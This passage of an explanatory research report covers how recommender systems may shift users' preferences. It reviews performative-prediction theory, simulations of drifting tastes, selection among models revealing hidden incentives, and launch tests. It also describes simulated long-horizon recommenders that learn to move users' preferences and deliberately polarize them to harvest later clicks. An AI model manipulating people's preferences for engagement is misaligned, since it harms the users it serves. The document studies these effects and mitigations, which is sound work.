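Now suppose that each time a user sees a topic, her click rate for it rises by 0.001. She starts out clicking on gardening videos with probability 0.10 and on cycling videos with probability 0.09. The system is greedy, meaning it always shows the topic with the highest predicted click rate, and the company retrains it every night.

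The system shows her gardening first, which makes gardening more attractive to her, so it shows gardening again. After 100 showings, her click rate is 0.20 for gardening and still 0.09 for cycling, although she began almost indifferent between the two.

No step of training rewarded shifting her preferences. Each night's training only fit the model's predictions to the log. The system would have shown her gardening 100 times even if the showings had no effect on her, so the shift is a by-product.

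The outcome also depends on luck. If the system estimates each starting rate from 1,000 showings to new users like her, it will rank the topics in the wrong order about 22% of the time. With 10,000 showings of each, that falls below 1%. If it wrongly starts with cycling, her click rate for cycling after eleven showings is 0.101, so cycling has become the better choice and the later data won't reveal the mistake. Two people who start with identical tastes can end up with opposite ones, and each log will look as though the recommender found someone who was already an enthusiast.

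A system that planned 100 showings ahead would make the same choice here as the greedy one, because always showing gardening brings 14.95 expected clicks and always showing cycling brings 13.95. As with video B earlier, the planner would choose differently only if her click rate for cycling rose faster with each showing. If each showing raised it by 0.002, always showing cycling would bring 18.90 expected clicks, and the planner would switch to cycling.

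### Where retraining settles

The theory of performative prediction asks what happens when a company retrains many times on data that its own models have influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded it with a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They write one round of retraining as

θ_next = the θ that minimizes E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_now)

θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a user's data and response, and D(θ) for the data people generate while model θ is running. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it generates gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it generates.

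Retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far people's data move when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that ratio. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of people who always do the opposite of what the model predicts, so that successive models alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

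Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal with a biased coin, which can stand for a user deciding whether to click. Let X be +1 for a topic she leans towards and −1 for one she leans away from. The model predicts a click rate of ½ + θX, and her actual click rate is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is her own leaning and εθ is the effect of the prediction on her. They show that the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the results for the topic she leans towards are as follows.

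| Model | θ | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any influence | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.2333 |

Retraining moves θ from 0.100 to 0.120, then 0.124, then 0.1248, and it settles at 0.125. The optimal model overstates her click rate by more than three points, yet it has lower error than the model retraining reaches. Its exaggerated prediction pushes her click rate further from one half, which makes individual clicks easier to predict. This is a small example of Russell's mechanism. Retraining doesn't find the optimal model because it fits predictions to a fixed log, where exaggerating only increases the error.

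That is the strongest formal reason to think that plain retraining does not optimize for influence. Retraining still isn't neutral, since the stable model raises her click rate from 0.60 to 0.625. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε/γ. When people respond only weakly to predictions, a system that exploited its influence would therefore end up close to where retraining does.

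The proof rests on assumptions that real recommenders may not meet. The most important is that people's responses don't depend on what they were shown before, so the same model must produce the same data on any date. The gardening example breaks this assumption, because the same recommendations get a click rate of 0.10 on the first showing and nearly 0.20 on the hundredth. The loss must also have the right shape, and the system must observe the outcomes it needs. The theorem concerns prediction error, so it describes what training optimizes but doesn't limit what happens to people when a platform ranks by the predictions.

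Later extensions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, kept some restriction on how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes it. The paper considers any learner with no regret, meaning that its average error eventually gets as low as that of the best single model picked in hindsight. If a company chooses at random among the successive models such a learner produces, the mixture is stable however people respond, and a version of the result covers people whose behaviour depends on every earlier model. But a stable mixture need not be optimal or leave people unchanged. Stability only means that the predictions fit people's behaviour after exposure to them, even if their tastes have changed completely.

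Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time to illustrate where retraining ends up. One part of a video's watch time, s, doesn't depend on the model and might reflect the video's quality. Another part grows with the model's own prediction, because a higher prediction gets the video displayed more prominently. If the strength of this feedback, b, is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a prediction of s/(1 − b). With b at 0.5, a video with an s of four minutes ends up at eight minutes and one with an s of three minutes ends up at six, so both figures double but their order stays the same.

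In Hardt's formula, the strength of the feedback can also differ between videos, which can change their ranking. If the weaker video has a feedback strength of 0.7, its watch time settles at ten minutes and it overtakes the better one. Repeated retraining can therefore end up favouring whatever people are most easily led to watch, even though no training run is aimed at influencing them. In this model, people watch more because the video is more prominent. Their tastes need not have changed, but the arithmetic would be the same if they had.

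Hardt adds a way for a company to measure this feedback from three consecutive versions of its model. In the table's example, θ rose by 0.020 and then by 0.004, so the strength of the feedback is 0.004/0.020 = 0.2. The method fails if the audience is also changing for other reasons.

### Models in which tastes keep drifting

Other researchers have modelled users with memory, and most find that tastes don't settle. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user with a separate level of interest in each of 100 items. For some items, each click raises her interest by a small fixed amount, and her interest falls each time she ignores the item. For the rest, the directions are reversed. They call her interests degenerate if they move without limit away from where they began. They prove that, under mild conditions, her interest in any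 item degenerates if the system keeps showing it forever.

The simulation compares five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. The Oracle, a perfect myopic system, always knows the user's current interests and shows her the items she likes most. The Optimal Oracle maximizes long-run engagement by picking the items whose appeal grows fastest with clicks. It drove interests to extremes fastest by far, followed by the Oracle, two bandits and random recommendation. All but the random recommender soon narrowed the user's main interests to about five items. In this model, the gap between the Optimal Oracle and the Oracle shows how much planning adds, and the gap between the Oracle and random recommendation shows how much a system can shift interests without planning.

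When Jiang and colleagues made the Oracle explore by adding a little noise to its rankings, interests became extreme faster, and only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. The two-topic example in which cycling grows by 0.002 shows how a little exploration can speed it up. Suppose the system gathers data by alternating between the topics for its first 22 showings. The user's click rate is then 0.111 for gardening and 0.112 for cycling, so the greedy system shows only cycling from then on. Without planning, it has settled on the taste that is easiest to build. Jiang and colleagues note that once the fastest-growing items have risen to the top of the list, the Oracle and the Optimal Oracle recommend the same things.

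A growing catalogue helps more, because it lets a system avoid showing any item too often. In the simulation, steadily adding new items stopped the drift for both bandits and for random recommendation, but not for either Oracle, because both kept recommending the same favourites. On a real platform, the relevant unit may be a topic, and a topic can last for years however many new videos appear in it.

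In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, when real systems infer from one item how a user will like similar ones. Their own model uses matrix factorization, a common method that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and multiplies the lists to get a score. They say that many such systems don't meet the conditions of performative prediction. They assume that a user's actual chance of liking an item is always slightly more extreme than the system predicts, higher for items with positive scores and lower for those with negative ones. Each time the system corrects its prediction, the user's preference becomes more extreme again, so the process has no stable resting point. In simulations, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards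 either 1 or 0.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption, since the user always stays a step ahead. Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations of rare content are more informative. The simulated users initially leaned towards a type of problematic item that made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. However rare these items were, their share of the recommendations kept rising, with ordinary items that resembled them acting as a bridge. The narrowing was slower when the system explored more or updated its model of the user more cautiously.

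They also ran a three-week test on Facebook video, with 37,000 users in each group. For people who had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity, the treatment cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. These users' overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. The test did not measure tastes, so it can't confirm the drift. It suggests that the ranking system was not getting the most engagement it could over three weeks, as one would expect of a short-sighted ranker.

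*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models a user's tastes as a direction in space. Each recommendation turns that direction towards an item she likes or away from one she dislikes, in proportion to the strength of her reaction. If her affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1 and η is her sensitivity, each showing of the item divides the quantity (1/affinity² − 1) by (1 + η)². With η at 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of 0.1, almost indifferent, reaches 0.9 after 32 showings. A recommender can therefore keep showing any item a user likes even slightly and lose only a limited total amount of reward compared with a perfect match. This means high ratings don't prove that a system has discovered what someone already wanted. When a catalogue has fewer items than users, users whose tastes are near the same item also converge on it and become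 alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

They then ask how a system could leave a user's tastes unchanged. A random mixture of items on different sides of her current tastes can do this, because their pulls cancel out. This requires a varied catalogue, knowledge of her starting tastes and a user who becomes less impressionable over time. Always showing the closest available item doesn't work, because her tastes still shift towards it. Uniformly random recommendations also caused drift in Jiang and colleagues' model, so the mixture has to be designed to prevent it.

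All these models treat users as fairly passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead considers people who ignore some recommendations to limit how far their opinions drift. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) gives users fixed preferences and lets them decline what they don't like. In that model, users who blindly follow recommendations end up with niche and extreme content. But most simulated users get little from such content and rarely choose it, so the recommender learns to show it less. Whether the loop amplifies extreme content therefore depends on how people respond to it, which is an empirical question.

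### Real data, assumed responses

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) ties these models more closely to real behaviour by training a simulation on records from online retail and music streaming. At each choice, a simulated user takes something from the recommended list with some probability and otherwise picks independently, according to a model of past behaviour. The choices then feed back into the recommender. When that probability was held constant, each user consumed a narrower variety of items over time under every recommender tested. This simulation is a better guide to whether people's behaviour narrows than one with a purely invented population, but it does not show whether their tastes narrow.

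Kalimeris and colleagues also used real data, taking their simulated users' initial preferences from the 50 most active users in datasets of film and song ratings, but they assumed the formula for how those preferences change. Estimating that formula would require repeatedly measuring what the same people choose from the same items after different recommendations. Jiang and colleagues list the lack of direct observations of interests as a main limitation of their work. The models are good evidence that preferences can drift without planning, but a poor guide to how much they drift.

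### What myopia guarantees

On the forum, reallyeli proposed testing whether recommenders give up clicks now to gain more later from users whose preferences they have changed. A myopic objective rules out this strategy, except for accidents like those Krueger and colleagues found in their Q-learning experiment.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee that users' tastes stay the same, or even that they change only slightly. The changes can also have a consistent direction, because once enough people have seen items whose appeal grows with exposure, retraining can favour those items. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), which Russell co-wrote, says that even myopic systems can cause systematic and undesirable preference shifts. Shortening the horizon is therefore a reasonable way to stop a recommender from acting on incentives to change preferences, but it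 doesn't reliably protect users from such changes.

The guarantee also covers only the training run. A company that retrains every night still has to decide which versions to keep, and if it judges them by months of results, it can end up selecting for the gains that training left out.

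## When selection among models reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues used two small problems and a simulated news site to test whether selecting among models can reveal an incentive that training hides. In each, they took learners whose training ignores their effect on later data, and compared the learners' behavior with and without an outer loop that selects among them.

### Population-based training

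*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the outer loop that most of these experiments use. Many copies of a learner train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the method scores every learner. It then replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, changes the settings slightly at random, and resumes training.

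The score used to select learners can measure something that their training does not optimize. Jaderberg and colleagues applied the method to English-to-German translation and selected learners by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that training usually can't optimize directly. The BLEU score on the test set rose from 22.30, for a highly tuned baseline, to 22.65. In a recommender, the selection score could include effects on users that training leaves out.

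Krueger and colleagues note that this method has more control over learners than most automatic tuning does. It copies a learner's settings and everything it has learned, many times in a single run. If one learner happens to find a strategy that scores well, the whole strategy can spread to others.

### A worse prediction that pays off later

In the first problem, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers with no information to go on. Both are random draws centred on 0, so the best guess for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² in one hidden state and is exactly 0 in the other. If the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step.

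Training penalizes squared error. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number, instead of 0, adds about 0.25 to the current expected error and removes σ² from the expected error at the next step. Over many steps, this guess lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is more than 0.25. A learner that minimizes only the current error should never make this guess.

Learners training on their own almost never guessed above 0.5. Under population-based training with large populations, they often did, even though selection was based only on the error on the last step of each interval. Each learner's guess is a single number that training changes slowly, so a learner that guesses above 0.5 on the last step almost certainly did so on the step before. Its score therefore reflects both the harm from the bad guess on the last step and the benefit of the guess before it.

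### A game against one's past self

The second problem is the game of cooperating and defecting described earlier, with these rewards:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0. A myopic learner should still defect, so cooperation counts as failure here. Cooperating corresponds to a recommender giving up clicks now to get a more profitable user later.

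The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It trains by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with a discount factor of zero. When trained alone, such learners almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then ran population-based training with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and cooperation became common when populations were large and the intervals between selection steps were short. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals make that learner more likely to be copied before its own training pushes it towards defecting.

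One reason selection among models can reveal a hidden incentive is that it acts over a longer period. When a second REINFORCE learner replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximized the total reward over each interval, cooperation emerged only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when it could compare learners only by their reward on that step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

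Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so a copy of it replaces one of the others. At the next step, the original defector defects again and earns −½ because its previous action was also a defection. The copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, so a copy of that copy replaces the original. From then on, both defectors follow a defection and earn −½, less than the cooperators' 0, and within a few steps copies of cooperators replace them both.

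Similarly, a company metric such as clicks on a single day can favour a recommender that has changed its users' preferences, if the recommender served the same people for some time beforehand.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

Correlation between successive choices also explains why the Q-learning agent described earlier sometimes kept cooperating. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each choice and usually makes the choice with the higher estimate. If each choice had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

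But this agent explores only 10% of the time, so it mostly repeats the same choice. During a run of cooperation, nearly every cooperative choice earns 0. An occasional defection earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher of the two, the agent starts to defect repeatedly, earns −½ each time and soon rates defecting below cooperating again. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the agent spent most of its time cooperating, even though it never estimated how one choice affects the next reward.

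The appendix makes this result look more fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, which includes the five mentioned earlier, the agent failed in 10. Krueger and colleagues also had to set up the start by hand. They gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. When the failure did occur, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps. Still, these experiments give little reason to think such failures are common.

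### A simulated news site

The third experiment is closer to a real recommender. It simulates a site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, chooses which type of article to put at the top. The user then clicks on an article according to their interests.

After each visit, users of the visitor's type become more or less loyal to the site, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article always grows. The user base and users' interests therefore shift even without selection among models, and the experiment tests only whether selection makes those shifts faster or larger.

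Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners on separate copies of the site that began with the same users. In the trials with population-based training, copies of the most accurate learners replaced the least accurate every ten steps. Compared with trials without selection, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

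Some of this would happen without any incentive to change users, since higher accuracy alone speeds up drift on this site. The researchers therefore also compared shifts at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and with smaller ones at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive.

The news experiment is weaker evidence than the two small problems because it doesn't show any learner giving up accuracy for a later gain, whereas learners in the small problems visibly accepted a worse immediate result. Comparing learners at equal accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because users whose interests have narrowed are easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a world where recommendations leave users unchanged would be more decisive.

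The result also depends on the simulation's setup. It held when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality".

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose removing the incentive with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then raises the next learner's reward instead of its own. Because population-based training compares the learners with one another, this makes the cooperating learner less likely to survive.

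With swapping, learners in both small problems behaved nearly as they did without selection, and the Q-learning failures disappeared completely. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the news site, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts under population-based training, and without selection it mostly hampered learning. The researchers think this is because the copies of the site drift apart, so the best recommendations on one copy may be wrong for the next.

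It may also matter that past cooperation in the game helps whichever learner comes next, whatever that learner does, while greater interest in a topic helps only a recommender that shows the topic. In the earlier example with videos A and B, only B grows more appealing with each showing. If one learner always shows A, another always shows B, and each keeps its own users, the learners tie at nine showings. If a coin toss assigns each user to a learner before every showing, users have seen B half as often, so the learners tie at 17.

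Swapping therefore delays the advantage of showing B but does not remove it. The length of the delay depends on how many learners show B. If only one in twenty does, the tie comes at 161 showings, but if nearly all do, it comes almost as early as without swapping.

### From population-based training to launch tests

Platforms mostly select among recommenders with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to groups, give each group a different version and compare the results. For such an outer loop to select for influence over users, four conditions must hold:

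- Selection happens repeatedly, and whatever made the winner successful carries over to the next round.
- The metric covers a period after users have changed.
- The candidates differ in how they change users.
- Each candidate keeps its own users, so that it benefits from having changed them.

Platforms test often. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarize a workshop with experimenters from 15 platforms. They estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, though these include tests of prices, notifications and advertising as well as ranking.

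It's less clear how much carries over when a company selects among rankers. Population-based training copies the whole learner, but a company that launches a new ranker may keep retraining it on new data. A quirk of one trained model could then disappear, while a change to the ranking weights or the definition of reward would remain. Selection can therefore build up influence on users more easily through these lasting design choices.

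Automation makes model selection at some companies more like the selection in the experiments. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language models propose changes to a ranker's architecture, training and reward. A fast loop screens the proposals on logged data, and a slower loop tests the best ones live and ranks them by metrics that take days or weeks to collect. The system runs about 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run between one and ten. People review the final metrics.

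Selecting models on logged data, like training on it, can't reward a candidate for changing users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 automated evaluations of this kind at a gaming app run by the Chinese company NetEase, where engineers still decide which candidates go to live tests. The paper warns that when each accepted result becomes the baseline for the next comparison, lucky measurements accumulate and look like progress. So a long series of apparent improvements isn't evidence that selection has found anything real, including a way to influence users.

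Live tests can reward influence, but only if it improves the measured results before the test ends. With videos A and B, a test that stops after five showings per user favours the ranker that shows A, while one that continues to twenty favours the ranker that shows B. Sigerson and colleagues say that typical tests last from three days to three months, and that platforms extrapolate from them to the long-term results they care about. They cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, so effects of any kind that emerged between those points rarely changed the decision.

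Google has used much longer tests for search advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how it measured changes in people's willingness to click on ads. One group saw a new version for months. Each day, a new comparison group was drawn from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version, and this group saw the new version for that day only. Both groups saw the same version on the day they were compared, so any difference in clicking came from what they had seen before.

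The daily redraw works like context swapping but avoids its weakness in the example of A and B. People drawn from the large pool have almost never seen B, so B's click rate among them stays near 0.06 and A wins however long the test runs. A company that chose which rankers to launch using only these daily groups would not favor rankers for shifts they had caused.

Google, by contrast, deliberately counted changes in users when it judged launches, using a measure that Hohnhold and colleagues built from the long tests. It changed its ad auction in 2011 and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. People designed this outer loop to take account of changes in users. It favoured fewer and better ads, because bad ads had made people less willing to click. Users may only have learned that the ads weren't worth clicking, which would be a change in what they knew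 rather than in what they liked.

Candidate models must also differ in their effect on users, and many probably differ very little. One change to the YouTube system switched a ranker to a different optimizer (the procedure that updates a model during training). That switch may have little effect on recommendations. Another change added a signal of active engagement to the reward, which could affect them more. Wang and colleagues report business metrics for these changes, so it's unknown whether either one altered what people like.

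Even a real difference in how much two models influence users decides a test only if it outweighs the other differences between them. For chatbots, *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) splits the long-run gap between two models into a gap on the same prompts and a gap caused by each model leading people to write different prompts. If the first gap is large enough, the second can't reverse the ranking. Freitas-Groff's argument that direct clicks dominate has the same structure, and so does the exception for near-ties. Near-ties are common on a mature platform. All but one of the launches Wang and colleagues list raised the metric for the relevant part of YouTube by 0.06% to 0.21%.

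An A/B test with separate user groups meets the last condition fairly well, since each version keeps its users until the test ends. However, the versions often share training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test that promoted recent content in some countries. In the other countries, people engaged more with that content where viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the treated countries. Data from one version had apparently changed what the other recommended. The other version can learn from such data, but it doesn't get the users whose tastes have changed.

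Sharing data between versions can also make the worse one win a test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that a greedy algorithm, which performs badly alone because it never explores, can beat a better algorithm by learning from the data the better one collects by exploring. A company could then launch the kind of greedy system that locks users into early favourites, even though nothing rewarded the system for changing users' preferences.

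Testing models on separate groups of users also hides influence that works through a whole community. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, note that a version shown to a small group can't start a trend or lead creators to make different content. At Roblox, the gaming platform where they work, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in two tests but improved results after both launches. If a recommender changes tastes in this way, tests before launch will show little of the resulting gain.

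When the next test reassigns users to groups, any users whose tastes a version has lastingly changed are divided among all the new candidates. The other candidates then share the benefit of that change, so launch tests mainly favour influence that improves a version's results quickly.

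## Simulated recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender trained with long-horizon reinforcement learning can benefit from changing users' preferences without an outer loop, because its own objective includes users' later behavior. To test whether such recommenders actually learn to do this, researchers have used simulated users, whose preferences they can measure directly before and after the recommendations.

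### Convenient preferences

The experiment that Russell cited to the Senate comes from the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues. In the experiment, every preference and item is a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and her preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At each step the recommender picks one of six feeds, each dominated by content from a different part of the circle. The user then chooses an item, favouring those that are common in the feed and fit her preferences.

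Her preferences then shift according to a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. The simulated user expects later feeds to resemble the current one, so she leans towards preferences that would make her enjoy them more, while still giving weight to what she likes now. If the feed keeps showing her one kind of content, she gradually comes to like it.

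Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, slightly around 80° and strongly around 270°. By their formula, when users see an even mix of content, average engagement with the item they pick is about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. Users start near 130°, so the region with higher engagement is also much further away.

The researchers trained recommenders on these users with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They changed only the discount factor between versions, setting it to 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. The table gives average totals per user. The last two columns rescore the same chosen items by the preferences the user started with and by those she would have developed under random recommendations.

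| Training | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy moved users' preferences to around 270° and got 31% more engagement than the myopic policy. But measured by those users' initial preferences, the items they chose had a value of about zero. An item at 270° is a perfect match for a user whose preferences have moved there, but it scores −0.77 for a user still at 130°.

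The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Its training did not reward later engagement, so that shift is a by-product. Since only the discount factor differed between the two runs, the additional shift under long-horizon training is good evidence that the policy shifted users as a means to later engagement. This comparison is cleaner than the one on Krueger and colleagues' news site, where selection also changed the learners' accuracy.

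Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. They also chose to make the reward large at 270°. If choices had been equally random everywhere, this reason to move users would have disappeared.

### Penalizing shifts that nobody has vouched for

The lower half of the table shows what happened when Carroll and colleagues penalized preference shifts. They listed two "safe shifts", changes they were fairly willing to trust, and penalized the recommender for departing from them, without trying to define a bad shift. One safe shift was no change at all. The other was the change that random recommendations would produce, which they call the natural preference shift and use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

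The penalty scores each chosen item by the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, with equal weight. For example, a user might start at 130° and be converted to 270° when her preferences would otherwise have drifted to 80°. An item at 270° then scores 1 by her actual preferences, −0.77 by her initial ones and −0.98 by her natural ones, for a total of −0.75. Had she stayed at 130°, an item there would have scored 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64, so the recommender no longer gains by converting her.

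With the penalty, the recommendations from long-horizon training scored 6.21 by the users' initial preferences, up from −0.08 without it. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than under the plain myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower engagement, but a platform would notice a drop of that size.

The penalty also differs in kind from the path-specific objectives described earlier, which don't reward changes in taste. A recommender that is rewarded for suiting the user's initial preferences has an incentive to keep those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues want to avoid that too, which is partly why they added natural shifts to the list. They accept that any such list will be incomplete and will penalize some harmless changes.

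*Constructive Alignment (2026)* proposes a related limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences, both in one step and in total, relative to a baseline policy. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the limits. Where preferences can't be observed, the paper suggests comparing what the person would choose in a fixed decision context, which is close to this report's definition of a preference shift.

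A company would also have to estimate these shifts before launching anything. Carroll and colleagues tested whether it could do so from ordinary logs, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. They trained a neural network on 7,500 of them to infer users' preferences from their feeds and choices and predict how those preferences would change under a new policy. They gave the network the formula for how users choose, but not the rule for how preferences change.

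The network ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the worst one, the unpenalized long-horizon policy. It estimated that the items chosen under that policy were worth 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, but the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. Policies trained in the network's simulation still improved with the penalty, reaching 5.61 by initial preferences when tested on the true simulated users.

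These logs were also more informative than a platform's logs, which mostly record people being offered what they already like. Half the simulated histories came from feeds picked at random, and the other half came mostly from an even mix of all content.

### Polarize first, collect later

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a point for each click. There are five types of user:

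| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The numbers are starting click probabilities, and a single rule changes them. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. In the same way, seeing a left-wing post raises a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing posts. The centrist's probabilities stay fixed.

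The learner used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. Its inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked, not the click probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple, tabular form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-learning versions common in industry might settle on a harmless policy even when a manipulative one yields more reward.

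The policy it learned for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed left-wing and centrist content, which revealed how the users leaned. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then showed left-wing posts for the second half and got the extra clicks. The policy for right-wing users was the same with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5% of the rest.

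The policy showed the centrist what she had liked from the start. She serves as a rough control, because she was the one user the learner couldn't polarize and the same learner sent her no run of unwelcome posts. reallyeli's test on the forum was meant to detect the way it treated the other users.

The strategy increases total clicks, as a simple calculation shows. Showing a right-wing post to the strongly left-wing user loses 0.30 expected clicks, because her chance of clicking is 0.10 instead of the 0.40 for a left-wing post. If that post raises her left-wing click rate by 10%, to 0.44, each later left-wing post gains 0.04 expected clicks, and eight of them make up for the loss. Over the 30 steps, showing her only left-wing posts brings 12 clicks, while showing seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones brings about 18.

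If each opposing post raised the rate by only 1%, it would take 75 later posts to make up for the first one, more than the simulation contains, and the strategy would fail. The result therefore depends mainly on the size and direction of the backlash.

Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on a field experiment published in 2018 by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to follow an account that repeated messages from the opposing political side for a month. Republicans became more conservative, while the change among Democrats was too small to tell from chance. The result supports some backlash among Republicans, but the simulation assumes an effect on both sides that builds up within a few posts. The experiment also measured opinions on policy, not clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model greatly simplified and say they wanted an environment in which a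 learner could tamper, not a realistic account of polarization.

They also compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The two policies earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because retraining kept producing the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one would have done about as well. The result can also be read as supporting Freitas-Groff, since deliberately polarizing users earned little more than a simple search for their existing tastes. However, about three of the alternative's ten random posts come from the opposing side, so it also polarizes users a little by accident.

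A designer could also reward polarization directly. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), built on this simulation by training some agents to polarize users and others to depolarize them. This differs from Russell's concern, in which nobody asks for the change. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening.

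### Splitting clicks into understanding and manipulation

A new algorithm may get more clicks because it understands users better or because it influences them more. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark to distinguish the two. Before making any recommendations, the benchmark shows each simulated user every item individually and treats the items she is most likely to click as her favourites. It then trains a recommender, lets it interact with her, and measures the click rate and the share of clicks that go to those favourites. If clicks rise while that share falls, Zhu and colleagues count the gain as manipulation.

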